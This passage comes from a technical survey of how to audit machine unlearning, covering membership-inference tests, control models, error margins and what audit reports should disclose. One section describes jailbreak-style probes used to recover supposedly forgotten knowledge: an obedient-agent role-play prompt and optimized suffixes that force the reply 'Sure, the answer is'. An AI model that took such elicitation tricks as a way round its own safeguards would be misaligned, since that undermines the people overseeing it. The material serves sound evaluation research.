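Gradient ascent appeared to succeed when tested with ordinary texts, but not with planted ones. Du and colleagues tested a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The earlier version of the test, U-LiRA, used ordinary texts and detected 21.01% of the deleted ones before unlearning and 1.63% afterwards. U-LiRA+, which used planted texts, still detected 17.23% after unlearning. The researchers report that retraining did erase the planted texts thoroughly, so the extra detections do not seem to come from U-LiRA+ flagging every text.

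But by the earlier formula, verifying a false-positive rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent negatives with no false alarms, and Du and colleagues audited only 64 texts at a time in their before-and-after comparison. Mislabelled texts are also a worst case, chosen because models have to memorise them, so their survival does not show how much of an ordinary text survives. The method works only for classification tasks, and the developer has to plant the texts before training.

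### Separating leakage from efficacy

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) traces another weakness of U-LiRA to its reference models. U-LiRA relies on the assumption that an unlearned model and a retrained one will give similar scores to a record that was never in the training data. But unlearning other records can change this record's score too. The researchers found that unlearned and retrained models often gave clearly different scores to records that neither had trained on. When a record's score fits neither reference well, the test may wrongly report that the record was in the training data.

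Their method, RULI, adds shadow models that never trained on the record but did go through unlearning of other records. The negatives in Dorna and colleagues' test of metrics lacked exactly this treatment. With these models, the auditor can ask two separate questions:

leakage ratio = fit to models that learned and unlearned the record / fit to models that never learned it but unlearned other records

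efficacy ratio = fit to models that learned and unlearned the record / fit to models retrained without it

"Fit" here is the probability of the observed score under each set of shadow models. The leakage test checks whether someone with only the unlearned model could tell that the record was once in the training data. The efficacy test checks whether unlearning gives the same result as retraining, so the auditor also needs outputs from retrained models.

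A model can fail an efficacy comparison without retaining the deleted record, because the unlearning method may have changed the model's outputs generally. Naderloui and colleagues give an example in which the comparison easily separates unlearned from retrained models on a record that is well protected against leakage. An auditor who took that difference as proof of retained content would raise a false alarm. Leakage does not prove retention either, because an unlearning method can push the loss on a deleted record so high that an auditor can tell the record was once in the training data.

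At a false-positive rate of 1%, RULI detected up to 54% of chosen seven-word sequences after unlearning based on gradient ascent, and at least 20% of chosen images. The researchers chose records that models memorise strongly, so these figures apply to the most exposed people in a dataset and would be too high for the average person.

### Letting chance choose the forget set

A developer who controls the training can avoid most of these comparison problems by choosing the forget set at random. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) divide the candidate data into batches and randomly select half of them in each run. The model trains on the selected batches and then unlearns them, but never trains on the others. The auditor is given the unlearned model and guesses which half each batch belonged to, and may skip unclear ones. If unlearning is perfect,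 the model contains no information about which batches were selected, so the guesses are right half the time on average.

Unlike the two-sample tests, this design should not raise extra false alarms when batch size or training length changes. A model retrained on the fixed retain set contains no information about the random draw, whatever its training settings. Texts that are predictable or have near-copies in the retain set do not help the auditor either, because they are equally likely to fall in either half.

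The researchers convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε. If a method's true ε is within the bound, the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%. They fit normal curves to the scores to make better guesses, but the guarantee holds even if those curves are wrong. The guarantee covers only the case where δ is zero.

On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 image classes instead of ten, the lower bounds on ε with a random forget set were 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retain set, 79.5 for gradient ascent, and 142.5 for a method based on second derivatives of the loss. The last method's formal guarantee holds only for convex losses, and a neural network's loss is not convex. Even an ε of 10 would allow some result to be 22,000 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so bounds this high rule out any useful guarantee. On text from Shakespeare's plays,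 the bound was only 0.17 for gradient ascent and 16.06 for fine-tuning. For model clipping, a noisy method with a valid guarantee, the bound stayed near zero.

These numbers make the contrast between certified and uncertified methods look sharper than it is. The auditors split the data into 4,500 single images for the uncertified methods and into six batches of 750 for the certified ones, because larger batches make a faint trace easier to detect. But there are only 20 ways to choose half of six batches. By the paper's formula, an auditor who guessed perfectly in all 100 runs for model clipping could have reported a bound of at most about 3.2, so a bound of 80 was impossible. A result near zero still means that the auditor guessed poorly.

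The design needs many runs of training and unlearning, so it tests an unlearning method and cannot show whether a particular finished model has forgotten a particular person's data.

### Forgotten facts and facts never learned

Auditors who have only the finished model face a much harder task. In *SVELA at EVALITA 2026*, Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2026) describe the SVELA competition, which they organised. Teams were asked to classify facts about invented actors as retained, forgotten or never used in training. The organisers had trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the actors' biographies and applied five unlearning methods. They kept some of the models hidden until the final evaluation so that teams could not tune their tests to those models.

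The never-used class lets the competition measure false alarms, because a test loses marks when it mistakes unknown facts for retained ones. The final score is the average F1 over the three classes. For each class, F1 combines the share of items assigned to that class that belong there with the share of the class's items that the test finds. The first three rows of the table give results for whole identities. The last row gives the expected score for random guesses made in the dataset's proportions of 64% retained, 16% forgotten and 20% never used.

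| System | Retained | Forgotten | Never used | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best team, 1B model | 0.667 | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.343 |
| Best team, 3B model | 0.674 | 0.177 | 0.218 | 0.356 |
| Organisers' baseline, 1B model | 0.769 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.281 |
| Random guessing in proportion | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.333 |

If the evaluation data had the same proportions, the best system barely beat random guessing. The baseline scores about as well as a system that always answers "retained".

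The tests were too weak to support a conclusion about the unlearning methods, because the teams' systems were little better than chance even at recognising retained facts, which the models had learned and nobody had tried to remove. Their low scores on the forgotten and never-used classes are therefore not evidence that unlearning worked, although perfect unlearning would also produce low scores by making the two classes impossible to tell apart.

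Single facts were harder still. Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, summarised the model's confidence in each word of its answer and trained a simple classifier on the summaries. On the smaller model, their average score was 0.318 for whole identities and 0.288 for single facts. On the larger model, it was 0.328 and 0.284. They attribute the drop to having less to average, since an identity comes with 20 questions and a single fact with one. They also take their lead over the baseline as evidence that confidence patterns are a useful signal. However, all four scores are below the 0.333 that proportional guessing would get, so the lead may show only that their classifier chose "retained" less often than the baseline did.

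## Reaching a verdict, and what to do when no clean control exists

To reach a verdict, the auditor runs the test with the same prompts, steps and restarts on the original model, the unlearned model and a never-exposed model. Only the amount by which the unlearned model outscores the never-exposed model counts as recovered content.

### Excess recovery

excess recovery = unlearned model's score after the test − never-exposed model's score after the test

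If unlearning had done nothing, the excess would equal the original model's lead over the never-exposed model. In a hypothetical example, an auditor runs an attack on all three models and then asks each one 400 questions. The table gives two possible outcomes, which differ only in the never-exposed model's score.

| | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66% | 66% |
| Unlearned model | 58% | 58% |
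| Never-exposed model | 40% | 56% |
| Excess recovery | 18 of 26 points | 2 of 10 points |

Someone who tested only the unlearned model would see 58% in both outcomes. In the first, much of the content has probably survived. In the second, the attack raises a clean model's score almost as high, so the 58% is very weak evidence that the content survived. The calculation uses final scores, so unlike the recovery ratio, it does not penalize a model for starting with a very low score after unlearning.

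With 400 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is about 7 points either way, so the excess is between 11 and 25 points in the first outcome and between −5 and 9 in the second. The fraction is even less certain. In the first outcome it is 69% (18 of 26), but the data are consistent with anything from about 46% to 92%. All the models answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question usually narrows the margin. If, in the first outcome, only one of the unlearned and never-exposed models was right on 120 of the 400 questions, the margin would be about 5 points.

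These margins account only for chance in the choice of questions, not for differences between training runs. If never-exposed models trained with different random seeds typically differ from their average by 3 points, the 7-point margin grows to 9. It grows further if the auditor wants to judge the unlearning method and not just this one model, because the unlearned model would also vary between training runs.

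That variation can be large. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with 75 random seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every classifier. Most methods' results varied more between classifiers than between unlearning runs on the same classifier. For the UNSIR method, accuracy on the forgotten images had an average variance of 38.6 between classifiers and 22.9 between unlearning runs. Ten unlearning runs on one classifier would therefore give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for one run on each of ten classifiers. With a method that variable, the margin in the invented example would be about 18 points, as large as the excess. Some other methods hardly varied, and retrained models typically varied less than unlearned ones. Lanyon and colleagues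 report that the problem extends to language models, where repeated training can be quick. A 1B model took about ten minutes to train on TOFU.

### Three verdicts

Before running the test, the auditor decides how large an excess must be to matter. The auditor can then use that limit to distinguish a reassuring result from an uninformative one.

| Verdict | Pattern of results |
|---|---|
| Content remains | The original model clearly beats the never-exposed one, and the whole interval for the excess lies above zero |
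| No evidence that it remains | The original model clearly beats the never-exposed one, the interval does not lie wholly above zero, its upper end is below the limit, and the unlearned model still works on other subjects |
| Test cannot tell | The original model does not clearly beat the never-exposed one, or the interval includes both zero and the limit, or the unlearned model is too damaged to answer |

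The first outcome in the example means that content remains. The second falls under "test cannot tell" because an interval from −5 to 9 is consistent with both complete removal and almost no removal.

Clearing a model takes more questions than many audits use. Suppose the unlearned model may score at most 5 points above the never-exposed model, and both score 40%. With 400 questions, the confidence interval for the difference still reaches 7 points, so the auditor cannot clear the model. Bringing the upper end below 5 would take about 740 questions. Even then, the verdict applies only to this test at this budget, and a stronger attack might recover some of the content.

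An auditor with several unlearned models, each from a separate training run, also needs a rule for combining their results. Gulati and Wunder pass an unlearning method if every run passes, fail it if every run fails, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. Averaging the runs instead could mislead. In one of their gradient-ascent settings, the averages over three runs met the limits on loss shift and perplexity, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test. The rule also protects against false alarms. If a test wrongly fails 5% of clean models and the runs are independent, it will fail all three in about one in 8,000 audits of a perfect method, but about 14% of those audits will be inconclusive.

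### When nobody can retrain the model

For a large pretrained model, a matched never-exposed model usually does not exist. Four substitutes are available, and each leaves a different question open.

A developer can train two smaller models by the same recipe, one with the content and one without. This gives a real false-positive rate, but only for small models, and a threshold taken from a small model can be misleading. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) used gradient ascent to try to make Llama 3 models forget ten TOFU authors, then measured the share of each answer's new content words that the model failed to give. Gradient ascent had removed very little at either size. The share was 54% for the 1B model and 2% for the 8B model, but the 1B model also failed to give 49% of the content words about authors it was supposed to remember, compared with 1%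 for the 8B model. A pass mark of 50% would have cleared the 1B model because it was bad at the task. Comparisons within one size are safer. An auditor who repeats them at two or three sizes can see whether the false-positive rate is rising, but extrapolating to the full-sized model is still a guess.

Invented content avoids the problem of size, because the auditor tests it on the audited model itself. But it hasn't been proven that the invented questions are as hard as the real ones would be for a clean model. Tiwary and colleagues put new names and details into TOFU's forget questions and found no significant difference between a retrained model's replies to the two sets at any of three model sizes. This is the right check, but it requires a retrained model, which an auditor with no clean control doesn't have. Invented people also don't appear on the web, so a model that does better on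 questions about a real person than on questions about an invented one may have learned the answers from documents that nobody asked the developer to delete.

When the content is recent, a model trained before it appeared can serve as the control. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 on a fantasy novel published after the model's training data ended. Llama 3 as Meta released it is an almost ideal control, because it never saw the novel and has the same size and architecture as the audited model. This control exists because the researchers added the novel by fine-tuning. If the content entered during pretraining, some of the audited model's lead over an older model will reflect general ability. The auditor can partly correct for that by subtracting the audited model's lead on invented questions of the same kind. If it beats the older model by 18 points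 on the forget questions and by 12 on the invented ones, 6 points are left to explain. The correction assumes that greater ability helps equally on both sets.

Planting content before training gives the cleanest comparison, as in the Hubble models, and users can do this too. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) describes earlier schemes in which users hide a trigger in their own records, ask for the records to be deleted, and check whether the model still reacts to the trigger. A reaction is strong evidence that the records still influence the model, since a clean model would not be expected to respond to an arbitrary pattern. The absence of a reaction is weaker evidence that deletion worked. Planted records are unusual, so their removal does not show that ordinary ones are gone, and a provider who recognises them can delete them with special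 care.

The substitutes work best together, since an error in matching difficulty is unlikely to produce the same result as an error in extrapolating from small models. If two of them disagree, the verdict should be inconclusive. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, suggest reporting levels of assurance instead of a pass or fail when testers don't fully know how influence travels through a model. The same approach suits an audit that relies on substitutes.

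### A published audit without a clean control

The rule can be applied to the broad audit by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, which is separate from the soft-token study. They tested models that had unlearned TOFU authors, the Harry Potter novels, or facts about real public figures from a benchmark called RWKU. They told the model to play an obedient agent, masked the key names, supplied related questions and answers, or optimised a suffix to make the model begin with "Sure, the answer is". They also tried a new method that perturbs the model's internal states.

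The researchers scored the original models on plain questions only and ran the audits only on the unlearned models. The published results include no retrained or never-exposed model. By the strict rule, every verdict would be "test cannot tell", but other evidence supports some of the conclusions. The scores in the table are ROUGE recall, the word-overlap measure described earlier.

| Case | Original, plain questions | Unlearned, plain questions | Unlearned, best audit | What survives |
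|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 30 public figures, trained to refuse | 0.794 | 0.456 | 0.805 | Knowledge very probably remains |
| Phi-3, 30 public figures, NPO | 0.629 | 0.769 | 0.773 | Unlearning had no visible effect |
| Llama 2, ten TOFU authors, NPO | 0.732 | 0.264 | 0.304 | Cannot tell |
| Llama 2, Harry Potter | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.779 | Some knowledge remains, source unclear |

The result for the Llama 3 model trained to refuse is convincing. The most effective audit, the obedient-agent prompt, brought the score back to the original model's level even though the prompt contains no information about the answers. It is hard to see how a model without the knowledge could do that.

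On the same benchmark, the results do not support the broader claim that the audits exposed residual knowledge. Of the 24 unlearned models, 17 scored higher than the original model on plain questions, before any audit. Unlearning cannot have taught them facts about celebrities, so a change in answering style probably raised their word-overlap scores, and a small gain under an audit could have the same cause. The audit lowered the score in 118 of the 168 combinations of model and audit. Most of these models probably still hold the knowledge, but their answers to the plain questions had already shown that.

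Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning works much better on TOFU than on real people, because the audits barely changed the TOFU scores. But the audits may have been too weak to find anything. Running them on a model known to hide the answers would have helped settle this. Testing a retrained TOFU model, which is freely available, would have shown whether 0.264 is high or low for a clean model. A difference of 4 points is also well within the margin of error on the ten-author test, which has only 80 questions, and the two-author test has only 16.

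The Harry Potter questions have a selection problem. The researchers kept 35 questions that exactly one of the two models, original or unlearned, had answered correctly. Since the original scored 0.973, the unlearned model must have failed nearly all of them. If an auditor selects questions that a model has failed, almost any change of prompt will raise its score, because the score has little room to fall. The unlearned model's later score of 0.568 on these questions is also odd. Either scoring by word overlap gave credit for wrong answers or the screening used a different standard.

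One exchange in the paper is better evidence than the averages. When the researchers asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts is, the unlearned model said there was no such character. When they asked who Albus Dumbledore is, it replied that he is the headmaster of Hogwarts. The second question does not mention Hogwarts or a headmaster, so the model still had the fact, whether from the novels or from the web.

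The researchers also drew 50 random answers to each question, reported the best one, and took high scores as a sign that knowledge from pretraining is hard to remove. This test needs a comparison with a never-exposed model more than any other part of the study. For example, one TOFU question asks for the job of an author's father, who was a florist. A model that guesses "florist" 2% of the time has a 64% chance of producing it at least once in 50 tries.

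Their ranking of methods is also doubtful. They conclude that preference-based unlearning resists audits better than refusal training. But Llama 3 answered questions about public figures better after NPO, a preference-based method, than it did before, so there was no visible removal for an audit to undo.

### Tests that miss what the model kept

Jia and colleagues study the opposite error, a test that finds too little. They argue that most metrics examine only the exact forget text, so a model can pass while keeping much of what it learned from that text. (They call such a pass a "false positive", which is the opposite of the usage here.)

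They looked for the remaining knowledge by fine-tuning the original model again on the forget set and generating new sentences. They kept fluent sentences that the extra training had made more probable and whose internal representations were far from those of the forget text. They then applied seven metrics to the forget text and the kept sentences in 18 unlearned models, covering the fantasy novel, toxic comments and hazardous biology.

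In 77 of the 126 comparisons, the average scores for the two kinds of text differed by more than half a standard deviation. In 68 of those 77, the derived sentences scored as less thoroughly unlearned. Differences of that size were most common for the novel (38 of 42 comparisons), followed by the biology (22 of 42) and the toxic comments (17 of 42).

This study also lacks a clean control. A language model wrote the derived sentences and the researchers filtered them for fluency, so even a model never trained on the novel might predict them more easily than the novel itself. Running the metrics on Llama 3 as released would show how much of the gap comes from the style of the sentences. Without that comparison, the study is still good evidence that a pass on the forget text does not guarantee a pass on related text, but it does not measure how much knowledge survived. The researchers limit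 their argument to cases where the aim is to remove knowledge, so the derived sentences don't matter if someone only wants an exact record deleted.

The remedy is to calculate the excess twice, once on direct questions and once on questions that reverse, reword or build on the forgotten facts. An excess of 1 point on direct questions and 15 on reversed ones would mean that unlearning had stopped the model from recalling the facts when asked directly, but not when asked in reverse. As with the direct questions, the second set can detect remaining knowledge only if the original model scores higher on it than the never-exposed model.

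### What an outsider can establish

A model's weights do not show how they were produced. Each training step changes the weights by an amount calculated from a batch of examples, and a different batch can produce nearly the same change. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) uses this to show that an owner can write a training log that leaves out the deleted record and still ends at the same weights, up to a small error. An owner who did nothing can therefore claim to have unlearned the record, and one who honestly retrained cannot prove it from the weights, because training on the record could have produced them too.

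Tiwary and colleagues want providers to supply the evidence. The provider measures how much each text's probability drops from the original model to the unlearned one, and the audit succeeds if the drop is larger for deleted texts than for retained ones. Where the drop is too small, their method trains the unlearned model to increase it. Because the audit score is then the training target, a good score shows only that the training worked. Their deployed system also uses the original model to write replies and the unlearned one to filter them, so the model that learned the deleted data is still in service even though the audit score averages 0.997 for the largest model and forget set.

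Other protocols use cryptographic proofs or secure hardware to show that the owner ran an agreed procedure. That helps against a dishonest owner, but checking whether the procedure removed the content still requires a test with controls.

An outsider who can only send queries may also raise false alarms by setting too strict a standard. Mazhar and Galhotra retrained a small heart-disease model without the data on smoking, then tested whether smoking still affected its predictions through other measurements. They found a substantial effect through blood pressure and body mass index, and called it residual influence. But the retrained model never had the smoking data, and any model that uses blood pressure would probably give a similar result. The finding is therefore a false alarm if the claim is that the deleted data left no trace, though the test is right if a regulator wants predictions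 that do not depend on smoking by any route.

Queries have a privacy cost as well. Tang and colleagues study an auditor who follows the rules but would also like to know whether a particular retained record was in the training data. For models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, they prove a lower bound on how much the audit helps:

auditor's advantage ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate) − error terms

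The error terms shrink as the training set grows. κ is larger when the retained record affects the model much as the deleted ones do, because a query that reveals leftover influence from the deleted records then also reveals the retained record. In the experiments, κ was close to zero for most records, but for the most exposed ones it was at least 0.2 when the deletion covered no more than a tenth of the data. If the audit misses 5% of incomplete deletions and wrongly fails 5% of honest ones, the advantage for such a record is at least 0.18 before accounting for the error terms. The auditor could then guess its membership correctly about 59% of the time instead of 50%.

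A more accurate audit therefore exposes more about the people whose data stays in the model. The proof assumes that the answers are noisy and that the queries are chosen independently of the retained record. Experiments on small neural networks showed a similar trade-off between accuracy and privacy, but nobody has proved it for language models.

### What an audit report should disclose

1. The claim under test (no influence, no knowledge or no output) and which result counts as positive.

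2. Every control model, how its developer trained it, and how the auditor checked that it had not learned the content. If the control is a substitute, the report should name what it leaves unproven.

3. The full procedure, including the number of attempts, how the auditor chose the settings and threshold, and any part of the answers that the test supplied.

4. The scores of the original, unlearned and never-exposed models before and after the test, with the number of questions, training runs and unlearning runs behind each.

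5. False alarms and detections as counts, such as 0 of 30, with confidence bounds.

6. Each model's performance on unrelated tasks, and the unlearned model's results on reworded and reversed questions.

7. The excess that the auditor decided in advance would be too small to matter, the interval for the measured excess, and the verdict.

8. Who ran the audit, what access they had, and which evidence came from the provider alone.
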